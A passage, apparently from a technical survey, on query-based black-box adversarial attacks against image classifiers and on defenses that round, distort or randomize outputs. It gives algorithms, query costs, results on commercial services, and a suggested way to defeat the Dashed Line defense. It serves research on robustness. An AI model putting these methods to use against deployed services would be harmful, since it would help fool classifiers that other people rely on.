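| Fast gradient sign method | 4.2 × 10⁻² | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| DeepFool | 4.3 × 10⁻³ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Carlini and Wagner | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

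The random walk found smaller perturbations than the fast gradient sign method on all five networks and smaller ones than Carlini and Wagner's attack on four. On the photographs, it came close to DeepFool. Carlini and Wagner's attack ran at its default settings and might have done better with tuning, so the table is stronger evidence that the walk performs about as well as gradient attacks than that it outperforms them. In targeted attacks, the walk's perturbations were 5 to 32 percent larger than Carlini and Wagner's in all three comparisons.

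For Inception-v3, the walk's result corresponds to an average change of 0.00025 per pixel value, which is less than one step on the 256-level scale (0.0039). Changes that small are possible only if the model accepts fractional pixel values. An attacker who has to upload an ordinary image file needs a somewhat larger perturbation, though still one that nobody would notice.

The price of working without a gradient is the number of queries. Brendel and colleagues counted how often each attack ran ResNet-50, averaged over 20 images:

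| Attack | Predictions | Gradient computations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | about 7 | about 37 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Boundary Attack | 1,200,000 | 0 |

At Clarifai's price of $2.40 per thousand queries, the 1.2 million queries needed to run the walk until it can get no closer to the original image would cost about $2,900 per image. An attacker can stop much sooner, because the walk closes most of the distance early. Brendel and colleagues note that far fewer queries are enough for a change that people can't see.

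Brendel and colleagues also tried the attack on two Clarifai models, one for more than 500 brands and one for more than 10,000 celebrities. They had no access to the models' design or training data. The service returned confidence scores, but the attack used only the top name, and it succeeded if the service named a different brand or person, or none. These models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks. For a few images, including the Shell and SAP logos, the perturbations were as small as on ImageNet. Most had a squared distance per pixel value between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², which is an average change of roughly 8 to 25 steps on the 256-level scale. Brendel and colleagues report that the noise is slightly noticeable in some pictures, but that most altered images are close to indistinguishable from the originals. They show ten examples and give no success rate, so the test shows that the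 attack can work on a commercial service, but not how often.

### Estimating the direction from yes-or-no answers

When a sideways step fails, the Boundary Attack goes back and uses the failure only to adjust the step size. But the attacker can also infer from the failure that the boundary lies in that direction. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) combines many such results to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to it. At the boundary, this is also the direction of the gradient of the attacker's objective, which is the score of the highest-scoring wrong class minus the score of the right one.

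The attacker starts from a point x on the boundary, picks B random directions u₁ to u_B, each of length 1, and sends the model the B images that lie a small distance δ from x in those directions. Let φ be +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. The estimate is

(1/B) · [φ(x + δu₁) · u₁ + … + φ(x + δu_B) · u_B].

The attack keeps each random direction that leads into the wrong-label region and reverses each one that leads back to the right label, so all of them point to the wrong-label side of the boundary. In their sum, the components along the boundary are random and tend to cancel, while those perpendicular to it add up.

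In the two-pixel example, the normal points 0.6 along x₁ for every 0.8 along x₂. Suppose the attacker is at x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.2 and tries small steps up and down in each pixel. The model returns B for both upward steps and A for both downward steps. Reversing the downward steps gives two steps that increase x₁ and two that increase x₂, so their average weights both pixels equally. This estimate uses four labels and no scores, and it is only 8 degrees from the true normal. With many random directions, the average converges to the true normal.

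One round of the attack has three parts:

1. Bisect between the original and the current image to reach the boundary.
2. Estimate the normal there, using 100 queries in the first round and more in later ones.
3. Step along the estimated normal into the wrong-label region, halving the step until the label is wrong. The next bisection then starts from this new point and ends closer to the original.

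The bisection has to be precise. If the point lies too far inside the wrong-label region, every nearby image also has a wrong label, all the answers are +1, and their average contains no information. For L2 attacks, Chen and colleagues stop the bisection when the interval has shrunk to d^(−3/2) of its original length, where d is the number of pixel values. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, that takes about 26 queries, compared with 100 or more for the estimate. Bisection never lands exactly on the boundary, so wrong labels usually still outnumber right ones. The attack corrects for this by subtracting the average answer from each φ.

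Chen and colleagues also proved that if the attacker knew the exact normal to the boundary, these updates would converge to a point where the line from the original input meets the boundary at a right angle. The nearest misclassified input meets this condition, but points farther away can too, so the attack can still miss the nearest one.

In high dimensions the estimate is much worse than in the two-pixel example. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, give a formula for a closely related estimate, which uses q directions at right angles to one another. The squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is on average

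(2(q − 1)/π + 1)/d.

For a 224-by-224 colour photograph, which has 150,528 values, an estimate from the labels of 100 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with the true gradient, so it is almost 89 degrees off. That is still about eight times the typical cosine of a single random direction, 0.0026, and the attack makes a new estimate in every round.

Chen and colleagues measured how much this saves. The figures are median L2 distances for untargeted attacks on a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10 and on ResNet-50 for ImageNet:

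| Queries | CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack | CIFAR-10, HopSkipJumpAttack | ImageNet, Boundary Attack | ImageNet, HopSkipJumpAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.78 | 0.56 | 36.86 | 9.75 |
| 5,000 | 2.34 | 0.21 | 31.95 | 2.30 |
| 20,000 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 2.71 | 0.84 |

On ImageNet, HopSkipJumpAttack found adversarial images closer to the originals with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000. A distance of 2.30 is about one and a half steps on the 256-level scale for each pixel value. Targeted attacks on photographs still needed many queries. After 20,000 queries, HopSkipJumpAttack's median distance was still 10.95, compared with 40.92 for the Boundary Attack.

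### Results on defended models

Chen and colleagues then attacked three MNIST classifiers, defended respectively by distillation, region-based classification and adversarial training. They counted an attack as successful if no pixel changed by more than 0.3, a common limit for MNIST.

The attack succeeded against the distilled network on 86 percent of images with 1,000 queries and on 99 percent with 50,000. With 10,000 or more queries, it did about as well as Carlini and Wagner's attack, which had full access to the network. Distillation had little effect on the number of queries needed, as one would expect if the distilled network's decision boundary is close to an ordinary network's.

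Region-based classification takes random points from a small cube around the input, labels each one with an ordinary network, and returns the majority label. The attack reached 82 percent with 2,000 queries, and with 10,000 to 50,000 it matched a white-box attack designed for this defense. It converged slightly more slowly than on ordinary networks because the vote is unpredictable close to the boundary. That unpredictability made the bisection unstable, so Chen and colleagues had to make it coarser.

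The label-only attack was less successful against the adversarially trained network. With 50,000 queries it succeeded on only 11.0 percent of images, leaving the network with an accuracy of 87.58 percent. The repeated fast-gradient attack, with full access to the weights, succeeded on 7.4 percent, and the best white-box results known at the time were close to the label-only result. If the network had only been hiding its gradients, it should have resisted the white-box attacks but failed against the label-only one, as the distilled network did.

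The Boundary Attack also did about as well as the white-box attacks on these defenses when it had enough queries and the measure was L2 distance. With only 1,000 queries, it found no adversarial examples. It also didn't work when the limit was on the largest change to any pixel, which was a serious gap because designers had built defenses such as adversarial training for that kind of limit.

Chen and colleagues then attacked a classifier that has no gradient. It turns each pixel into 0 or 1, depending on whether it exceeds a threshold, and passes the result to a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on the label, so its output changes only in jumps. With a threshold of 0.1, the classifier was 96 percent accurate on clean digits, but the attack found adversarial examples within an L2 distance of 3 for about 96 percent of them using 1,000 queries. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier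 was 94.5 percent accurate and harder to attack. It took 3,000 queries to bring the median distance down to 3, and 25,000 to reach 99 percent success at that distance. The Boundary Attack still had a median distance of 5 after 25,000 queries.

Arithmetic explains most of the difference between the two thresholds. Raising a black pixel just past 0.1 turns it into a 1, and an attacker could do this to all 784 pixels of a digit within an L2 distance of 2.8. At a threshold of 0.5, a distance of 3 is enough for only about 36 pixels. Neither version had a gradient, so the higher threshold made the classifier more robust by moving the boundary.

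All these attacks depend on labels for inputs very close to the decision boundary. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's owner could interfere by limiting queries near the boundary, or by adding an "unknown" label for low-confidence inputs, which would put a band of "unknown" inputs between the classes. The argument that hiding scores and gradients fails because it leaves the labels unchanged doesn't apply to the second defense, which changes the labels.

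### Query counts since then

Much of the later reduction in queries comes from a simpler search. When the limit is on the largest change to any pixel, several newer attacks change every pixel by the same amount and search only for the best pattern of increases and decreases. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) compares two patterns by testing both at the same trial distance. If only one changes the label, that pattern is better, and the attacker doesn't need to locate the exact boundary along either. If both change the label, the attacker tries a shorter distance, and if neither does, a longer one. With a well-chosen trial distance, a comparison takes four queries on average, whereas locating the boundaries by bisection would take about ten queries per pattern.

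A newer attack, in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, fooled ResNet-50 on all 200 ImageNet photographs in its test without changing any pixel by more than 0.05. It needed a median of 39 queries and an average of 180. In the same test, ADBA succeeded on 99 percent of the images within 3,000 queries, with a median of 100, while HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on 23 percent. These figures aren't comparable with the Boundary Attack's 1.2 million queries, which it needed to converge on the smallest possible L2 distance. The figures are also for untargeted attacks, whereas Ilyas and his co-authors needed 2.7 million queries to reach a chosen class at the same limit of 0.05.

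Progress on L2 distance has been less dramatic. With 10,000 queries per image on Inception-v4, Xu and colleagues measured an average distance of 11.65 for HopSkipJumpAttack and 3.92 for their own method, which carries over momentum from earlier steps and searches a coarser grid of pixels. A version that searched the full grid with guidance from two substitute models reached 3.05.

Targeted attacks still take thousands of queries. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, allowed 5,000 queries per image and gave the attacker one example of the target class. Their attack succeeded on 81.0 percent of CIFAR-10 images at a limit of 0.03, compared with 51.8 percent for HopSkipJumpAttack. On ImageNet it succeeded on 40.2 percent, even with a very loose limit of 0.2. Giving the attacker 30 examples of the target class raised this to 77.4 percent. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial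 Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity Approximations* (2026) describes label-only attacks as often needing up to tens of thousands of very similar queries.

The new methods work much less well against adversarial training. The attack with the median of 39 queries fooled an adversarially trained ImageNet network on only about half of the images within 1,000 queries. Yuan and colleagues got an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network to predict the chosen class for 5.7 percent of images with 5,000 queries.

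## Rounding, truncating and distorting the scores

An owner who doesn't want to remove the scores can round them, return them for only a few classes, or deliberately falsify them. If these changes leave every input's label the same, a label-only attack works exactly as before. Such defenses can stop only attackers who use the scores, and their designers have tested them almost entirely against those attackers.

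### Two decimal places

Suppose the owner of the one-pixel classifier rounds the probability of A to two decimal places. At x = 0 the model returns 1.00 instead of 0.9991, and it keeps returning 1.00 until the probability drops below 0.995, at about x = 0.17. An attacker who compares x = 0 with x = 0.01 therefore finds no difference.

A step of 0.2 is large enough to change the returned score, from 1.00 to 0.99. Dividing that change by the length of the step gives an estimated slope of −0.05. The true slope at x = 0 is −0.0091, so the estimate is more than five times too steep, but its sign is right, and the fast gradient sign method uses only the sign.

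Rounding hides the slope only where the model is very confident. Between x = 0.50 and x = 0.51, the rounded probability falls from 0.88 to 0.87, which gives an estimated slope of −1.0. The true slope is −1.05.

With more pixels, the attacker can change several at once. In the hundred-pixel version of the example, an attacker who raises one pixel at a time has to raise it by 0.17 before the answer changes, but raising all hundred by 0.0017 each is enough. The attacker then learns the combined effect of the group instead of the effect of each pixel.

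The drawback of longer steps is that the slope over a long step can differ from the slope at the starting point. *Output Randomization* (2021) reports that longer steps slightly raised the success rate of *ZOO*'s finite-difference attack against a digit classifier that added random noise to its scores, but sharply lowered it against an ordinary one.

Other ways of cutting down the reply affect a gradient estimate differently:

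| What the model returns | Difference after a very small step | What still gives the attacker a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded scores | Zero, unless the step crosses a rounding threshold | Longer steps, or images near the boundary |
| Exact scores for the top k classes | Accurate for those classes, missing for the rest | An image that already has the target class on its list |
| Ranked list without scores | Zero until two classes change places | Changes in rank |
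| Label only | Zero until the image crosses the boundary | Crossings of the boundary |

Returning exact scores for only the top few classes does little to stop an untargeted attack, which mainly needs the gap between the top two. It hinders a targeted attack more, because the target class usually isn't among the top few for the original image.

There is little direct evidence on rounding as a defense against adversarial examples. Fredrikson and colleagues had used it to stop their own face-reconstruction attack, and Tramèr and colleagues had found that it slowed some kinds of model theft. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (Aithal and Li, 2021) tested it against adversarial examples by reducing the scores from 32 bits to 8, 4 and 2 bits and running two finite-difference attacks on digit and CIFAR-10 classifiers. Rounding never lowered the success rate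 of either attack, and one attack succeeded on 99.89 percent of CIFAR-10 images at every precision.

That result is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic above. Two bits allow only four values, and if these are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, the 0.0001 step used in *ZOO* should almost never change the rounded score. Identical success rates at every precision suggest that the rounding left small differences intact. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about rounding to a fixed number of decimals, which probably does stop an attacker who uses only tiny steps.

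### Building a score from labels

Rounding a two-class probability to the nearest whole number leaves only the label. An attack that needs only labels can therefore also work against any milder rounding. Ilyas and colleagues designed such an attack by adapting one that uses scores.

The score-based version estimates a gradient from random directions instead of one pixel at a time. The attacker draws n random patterns u₁ to u_n, adds each to the image x and subtracts it, and computes

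(1/2nσ) · Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ,

where P is the probability of the target class and σ is a small step. Patterns that raise the probability count positively, and patterns that lower it count negatively.

If the model returns only the top k classes, the attacker starts with an image of the target class, so that the target is on the list. The attacker then moves the image as close to the original as possible while keeping the target on the list. Next, the attacker follows the estimated gradient to raise the target's probability, so that the image can move closer again, and repeats the two steps.

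When there are no probabilities, the attacker needs a substitute for P. Ilyas and colleagues first define a crude score from the target's place on the list,

R(x) = k − rank of the target class at x.

With a list of five labels, R is 4 when the target comes first and 0 when it comes fifth. They then average R over noisy copies of the image:

Ŝ(x) = (1/n) · [R(x + μδ₁) + … + R(x + μδ_n)],

where each δ shifts every pixel by a random amount between −1 and 1, and μ sets the size of the noise. If the model returns a single label, Ŝ amounts to the share of noisy copies that the model puts in the target class.

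In the one-pixel picture, let B be the target and μ be 0.05. At x = 0.72 the noisy copies lie between 0.67 and 0.77, and 70 percent of them fall beyond the boundary at 0.7. At x = 0.71 the share is 60 percent. The attacker can follow this slope of 10 even though both points have the label B. At x = 0 the share is zero and stays zero after a small step, so the attack has to work close to the boundary.

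Ilyas and colleagues used 50 noisy copies with μ = 0.001 for each value of Ŝ, and about 50 such values for each gradient. Dividing the median number of queries by the cost of one gradient gives a rough count of the steps each attack took:

| What the model returned | Success rate | Median queries | Queries per gradient | Gradients, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 | 50 | 230 |
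| Top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | 50 | 990 |
| Top class only | 90% | 2.7 million | 2,500 | 1,080 |

Removing the final probability meant the attack needed about 54 times as many queries. Almost all of that increase comes from the 50 noisy copies that replace each reading of the probability, since the last two attacks took about the same number of steps. The smaller increase between the first two rows comes from having to start at the target image and work back.

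The partial-score attack also worked on Google's Cloud Vision service, where the number of classes was unknown, the length of the list varied and the confidence values didn't add up to 1. Starting from a photograph of a dog, Ilyas and colleagues produced a picture that looked like a group of skiers, but the service labeled it "dog" with 91 percent confidence. No pixel value differed from the original photograph of the skiers by more than 0.1. They show only one example, so the test doesn't measure how often the attack succeeds there.

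### Scores that mislead

Some defenders give attackers false information instead of less information. *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense* (Kilcher and Hofmann, 2017) proposes a defense against attackers who train a substitute model. The defense shifts each returned probability by as little as 0.003, in whichever direction most increases the gradients in the attacker's training. The attackers' substitutes recognised digits little better than chance, while the defended model's top class stayed the same more than 99.9 percent of the time.

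Kilcher and Hofmann concede in a footnote that an attacker can convert the probabilities back into plain labels and continue the attack, though they expect this to require more resources. The attack they were trying to stop, by Papernot and colleagues, already used only labels.

Later designs target attacks that search by trial and error. The most common of these in recent tests is Square Attack, which changes random square patches of an image and keeps each change that lowers the margin, the top class's logit minus the runner-up's. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, usually shortened to AAA, falsify this margin. They divide its range into intervals of length τ = 6 and reverse the direction of change inside each interval. In the simplest version, AAA-linear, a true margin L appears as

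2τ⌊L/τ⌋ + τ − L,

where ⌊L/τ⌋ is L/τ rounded down.

In the one-pixel picture, the true margin at x = 0 is 7, but the attacker sees 11. At x = 0.05 the true margin has fallen to 6.5, but the displayed margin has risen to 11.5, so the attacker rejects the step. A longer step to x = 0.11 lands in the next interval, where a true margin of 5.9 is displayed as 0.1. The attacker seems to be almost at the boundary, yet every further step in the right direction makes the displayed margin larger.

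AAA also adjusts the top probability to better match how often the model is right. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 3.52 to 2.46 percentage points, with no loss of accuracy. After 2,500 queries of Square Attack with a limit of 8/255, the network was still right on 80.59 percent of images. Without a defense it was right on 0.09 percent, and an adversarially trained network was right on 67.44 percent. AAA had not corrected any of the network's errors, so its lead over adversarial training shows only that this attack failed to find them.

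Chen and colleagues considered an attacker who knows about the defense and therefore looks for increases in the margin instead of decreases. This attacker lowered AAA-linear's accuracy from 81.36 to 57.31 percent within 100 queries. In response, they proposed AAA-sine, which adds a wave to the true margin so that the displayed value alternately rises and falls as the attacker approaches the boundary. Its accuracy under the same attack was 76.41 percent.

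They also say that AAA doesn't protect against white-box, transferred or label-only attacks, and they warn that it would raise a model's score on AutoAttack in an "undesirable manner". They consider label-only attacks too slow to matter, based on a test of RamBoAttack against the undefended CIFAR-10 network. After 2,500 queries with an L2 limit of 1.5, the network still classified 94.10 percent of images correctly, compared with 0.31 percent under Square Attack. But another label-only attack, HopSkipJumpAttack, had reached a median L2 distance of 0.56 on a different CIFAR-10 network with only 1,000 queries, so the RamBoAttack test probably makes label-only attacks look much weaker than they are.

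### Changing direction, and the Dashed Line Defense

*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) describes a simple way around both versions of AAA. The attacker tries to lower the displayed margin until 23 attempts in a row bring no improvement, then tries to raise it until progress stops again, and keeps alternating. This works because each stretch of the displayed curve misleads an attacker going in one direction but correctly guides one going in the other.

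Against AAA-linear in the one-pixel picture, an attacker who starts at a margin of 11 makes no progress by lowering it. Raising the margin leads to x = 0.1, where it peaks at 12. Lowering it again takes the attacker over the drop to nearly zero, and raising it once more leads to the real boundary at x = 0.7.

Their own defense breaks the curve into short pieces so that neither direction is reliable for long. Let r be the distance from the true margin down to the bottom of its interval. Depending on r, the attacker sees one of two values above the bottom of the interval:

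- upper branch: hτ + (1 − h)r
- lower branch: hτ − hr

with τ = 6 and h = 0.3. The defense switches between the branches every fiftieth of an interval. On the upper branch the displayed margin falls as the true one falls, and on the lower branch it rises.

| x | True margin | Displayed margin | Branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5.0 | 0.30 | lower |
| 0.21 | 4.9 | 5.23 | upper |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 3.20 | upper |
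| 0.51 | 1.9 | 1.23 | lower |

An attacker who reaches x = 0.20 while trying to lower the margin gets stuck, because the displayed value is above 0.30 at every point between there and the boundary. Someone trying to raise the margin gets stuck on the upper branch in the same way.

Fu and colleagues prove that against a version that chooses the branch at random, the ordinary search succeeds with probability at most p^⌊(τ − ε)/ε⌋, even with unlimited queries. Here p is the chance of the upper branch and ε is the most that one step can change the true margin. If p and ε are both 0.5, the bound is about 1 in 2,000. The proof covers only attackers who follow the ordinary rule, and Fu and colleagues point out that others can easily defeat the random version. An attacker can repeat a query until both values appear and then use the higher one, which always moves in the same direction as the true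 margin. Fu and colleagues calculate that this takes five queries on average when both branches are equally likely, but it actually takes three. Because of this weakness, they recommend the fixed version.

They tested the fixed version on ImageNet with a limit of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. The table shows accuracy under attack for RegNet-Y, one of their three networks. In the last row, the attacker uses simulated annealing, which means sometimes accepting a step that looks worse, but less often as the search goes on.

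| Square Attack variant | No defense | AAA-linear | AAA-sine | Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.1% | 79.9% | 61.7% | 76.4% |
| Alternating | 6.9% | 17.5% | 41.5% | 77.7% |
| Simulated annealing | 61.5% | 68.5% | 62.6% | 66.3% |

Fu and colleagues take the lowest figure in each column as the defense's true strength, which puts Dashed Line well ahead at 66.3 percent. The other two networks kept 60.9 and 81.4 percent in their worst cases. But simulated annealing was a poor attack on everything. It left even the undefended RegNet-Y with 61.5 percent accuracy, so the 66.3 percent mostly reflects the attack's weakness.

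The formulas also suggest a better attack, which wasn't among the variants tested. Within each interval, displayed margins above hτ, or 1.8, come from the upper branch, and the rest come from the lower branch. An attacker who knows τ and h can therefore tell which branch produced a displayed margin and solve for the true one. A displayed 0.30 must come from the lower branch, so r = (1.8 − 0.30)/0.3 = 5. A displayed 5.23 must come from the upper branch, so r = (5.23 − 1.8)/0.7 = 4.9. This takes no extra queries and reduces the problem to attacking the undefended network. An attacker who doesn't know the two constants would first have to work them out from the replies.

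Fu and colleagues didn't run a label-only attack. They write that their method leaves the decision boundary unchanged and "neither helps nor harms defense" when the attacker sees only labels.

### Distorting at random, and Gradient Confusion Defense

A simpler way to distort the scores is to add random noise. Aithal and Li did this without changing the top class, and the success rate of one targeted attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 97 to 10 percent. An attacker can remove the noise by repeating each query and averaging the replies, but Aithal and Li calculate that this would take far too many queries when the probabilities are very small. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) reports that an attacker with white-box access needed only a small number of samples.

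*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes multiplying all the logits by a new random positive number for each query. This distorts the gaps between the logits but preserves their order. But if the model returns at least three exact probabilities, an attacker can remove the random factor using a single reply. The logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the gap between their original logits times the factor, so dividing one such logarithm by another cancels the factor. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio uses the same cancellation against oversized logits.

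Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, avoid randomness. For each query, their Gradient Confusion Defense computes the direction in which the true margin changes fastest, here measured between the top two probabilities. It then looks for a false set of probabilities whose margin appears to change in a different direction. In symbols, it tries to minimise

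⟨∇f(x), ∇f̃(x)⟩,

the inner product of the true gradient and the one that the attacker would infer, while limiting the total change to the probabilities. An exact solution is impractical, so the defense uses an approximation, and on ImageNet it changes only 20 of the thousand probabilities before rescaling them. If the top class changes in the process, a last step restores it.

With 1,000 queries and a limit of 0.05, Square Attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 network fell from 99.38 to 30.71 percent. Against a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, it fell from 97.90 to 33.83 percent, though AAA-sine lowered it further there, to 26.74 percent. Accuracy on clean images didn't change, and each prediction took about 15 percent longer.

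The false direction was often fairly close to the true one. Along ten attacks on CIFAR-10 images, the average angle stayed around 25 to 28 degrees, and on ImageNet many angles were near 50 degrees. A step 50 degrees off course still makes 64 percent as much progress as a perfectly aimed one. In the coin-flip test in *Prior Convictions*, the steps were about 78 degrees away from the true sign pattern and still fooled the classifier on most images. The angle alone therefore can't explain why Square Attack did so badly. On the CIFAR-10 network, its successful runs took only 11 queries on average, which suggests that the attack either succeeded almost at once or got stuck.

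Javeri and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks on the transformer. One averaged ten replies, which counters randomness but shouldn't help against a defense that always gives the same answer. The other, the Pendulum attack from *Random Logit Scaling*, reverses direction when progress stops. The first succeeded on 24.04 percent of images and the second on 30.12 percent. Both did worse than the unmodified Square Attack, so they hadn't adapted to the defense, and their results are little evidence of how it would fare against an attack designed specifically for it. Javeri and colleagues didn't test any label-only attacks.

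### The defenders' reply

Defenders have a practical reason for returning scores. Chen and colleagues argue that users need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, and Javeri and colleagues refer to deployed classifiers that must return confidence scores. Such a service can't remove the scores, but distorting them may at least stop the attacks that take the least effort. Chen and colleagues add that real attackers don't know which defense they face and would have to use queries and effort to find out.

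If the scores are meant for users, however, they have to remain useful after distortion. AAA does well here because it made confidence more accurate on average. Gradient Confusion Defense changed the probabilities by a total of 0.58 on average, equivalent to moving 29 percentage points of probability from some classes to others. In the one-pixel example, the Dashed Line formula would report 57 percent confidence at x = 0.20 and 99 percent at x = 0.21, when the true figure is 99 percent at both. A service whose users can tolerate that might do just as well to return only the label, which would withhold the scores that a score-based attack needs.

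How much a defender gains by forcing attackers to rely on labels alone depends on the attack. The gain is still large for targeted attacks on photographs, where Yuan and colleagues' method failed on most ImageNet images with 5,000 queries. It has nearly disappeared for untargeted attacks. Javeri and colleagues found that Square Attack needed an average of 134 queries to fool an undefended ResNet-50 with a limit of 0.05. The label-only attack in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* needed an average of 180 on the same type of network with the same limit, a difference of about 11 cents an image at Clarifai's old price.

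## Randomized models and query monitoring

Distorted scores don't affect an attacker who uses only labels, but that attacker still needs the model to give the same image the same label every time and the owner to keep answering queries. Some defenders therefore randomize the model so that its labels vary, while others watch for suspicious queries so they can stop answering them. Both methods can slow a label-only attack considerably, but neither corrects the model's errors.

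### Bisection with unreliable answers

In the one-pixel picture, ten bisection queries locate the boundary at x = 0.7 to within a thousandth. If each label is independently wrong with probability 0.1, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. An early mistake causes the largest error. If the first query, at x = 0.5, wrongly returns B, the attacker searches only between 0 and 0.5 and ends up close to 0.5, with an image that the model normally labels A.

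The attacker can send each query several times and take the majority label. If each answer independently has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, a vote among three is wrong only if at least two answers are wrong, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 percent.

| Answers per vote | Chance that a vote is wrong | Chance that all ten votes are right | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 35% | 10 |
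| 3 | 2.8% | 75% | 30 |
| 5 | 0.86% | 92% | 50 |
| 7 | 0.27% | 97% | 70 |

Voting takes many more queries when each label is almost as likely to be wrong as right. If each answer is wrong 45 percent of the time, the attacker needs about 160 answers per vote to reduce the vote's error to 10 percent.

The Boundary Attack has a similar problem at every step. If the model misclassifies an image that it normally gets right, the attacker accepts the step and crosses to the correct side of the boundary. Most later steps then fail, and the attack has no way to go back.

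### Noise on the input

The simplest way to make labels unreliable is to add a little random noise to each image before classifying it. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) does this with one line of code that adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) studies the same defense under the name RND, mainly against score-based attacks.

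In the one-pixel picture with σ = 0.01, the model practically never mislabels x = 0.5. It returns B 16 percent of the time at x = 0.69 and 46 percent of the time at x = 0.699. The noise therefore rarely changes the labels of ordinary images, most of which lie well away from the boundary, but it often changes the labels of a label-only attacker's queries, which lie very close to it. On CIFAR-10, Byun and colleagues found that noise of this size changed the labels of 2.1 percent of clean images but about a quarter of the images queried in label-only attacks.

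They tested four such attacks on CIFAR-10, allowing 10,000 queries per image and an L2 distance of 1. Sign-OPT and GeoDA, like HopSkipJumpAttack, use labels to estimate which way the boundary faces.

| Attack success | No noise | σ = 0.001 | σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 84.6% | 61.3% | 20.0% |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 89.2% | 81.9% | 22.7% |
| Sign-OPT | 91.2% | 23.4% | 22.8% |
| GeoDA | 76.5% | 12.2% | 12.4% |

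On ImageNet, with 20,000 queries and an L2 limit of 5, noise with σ = 0.01 cut HopSkipJumpAttack's success rate from 99.6 to 8.4 percent. The rate against an adversarially trained network was 36.0 percent, but that includes images the network misclassified before the attack began. In another ImageNet experiment, such images made up 26 percent of the total for the adversarially trained network and under 2 percent for the noisy one. The two defenses are much closer when these images are excluded.

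HopSkipJumpAttack is so sensitive to noise because it queries points extremely close to the boundary. When its current CIFAR-10 image is 0.5 away from the original, it queries points about 0.00016 away from the current image. Noise with σ = 0.01 typically moves each point about 60 times that distance toward or away from the boundary, so the labels contain almost no information about the direction the attacker is testing.

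The noise somewhat lowers accuracy on clean images. With σ = 0.01, Byun and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 91.34 to 90.57 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 76.13 to 75.47 percent on ImageNet. With σ = 0.02, it fell to 87.56 and 73.91 percent. Qin and colleagues used a larger CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy fell from 96.60 to 93.60 percent. Fu and colleagues tested only ImageNet photographs that their three networks had classified correctly, and found that RND made the networks misclassify 1.4 to 4.3 percent of them, depending on the network and the amount of noise.

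A randomized model can give the same image different labels, so it isn't obvious what counts as an adversarial example. In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) add noise inside the network instead of to the image. They call an input adversarial if the model's average output favours a wrong class, and they assume that the noise leaves the average output unchanged. It follows, as they acknowledge, that every adversarial example for the original model is still one for the randomized model. An attacker who wants a reliable mistake can move the input slightly past the decision boundary. For example, in the one-pixel picture with σ = 0.01, the model labels x = 0.72 as B 97.7 percent of the time.

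### PopSkipJump

HopSkipJumpAttack had already been somewhat unstable against region-based classification, where Chen and colleagues had to make the bisection coarser. In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) redesigned the attack for models whose labels are random.

The attack replaces ordinary bisection with a search that allows for errors. It assumes that the probability of the right label follows an S-shaped curve along the line between the two images, but not where the curve is centred, how steep it is or how often the model errs far from the boundary. The attacker starts with many possible curves, queries the point that should narrow them down most, and updates the probability of each curve after every reply. An unlikely reply shifts these probabilities but doesn't permanently rule out half the line. The search stops when further queries would save no more queries in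 the next stage than they use.

The next stage estimates the boundary's normal from random directions, and here errors do less harm. Every false label reverses one direction in the average and so cancels a correct one. If a fraction ε of the labels is false, the useful part of the average shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε, and the attacker needs

1/(1 − 2ε)²

times as many queries for an equally good estimate. For an error rate of 5 percent, that is only 23 percent more. PopSkipJump also takes its samples hundreds of times farther from the boundary than HopSkipJumpAttack does, which makes the labels more reliable if the noise is concentrated near the boundary.

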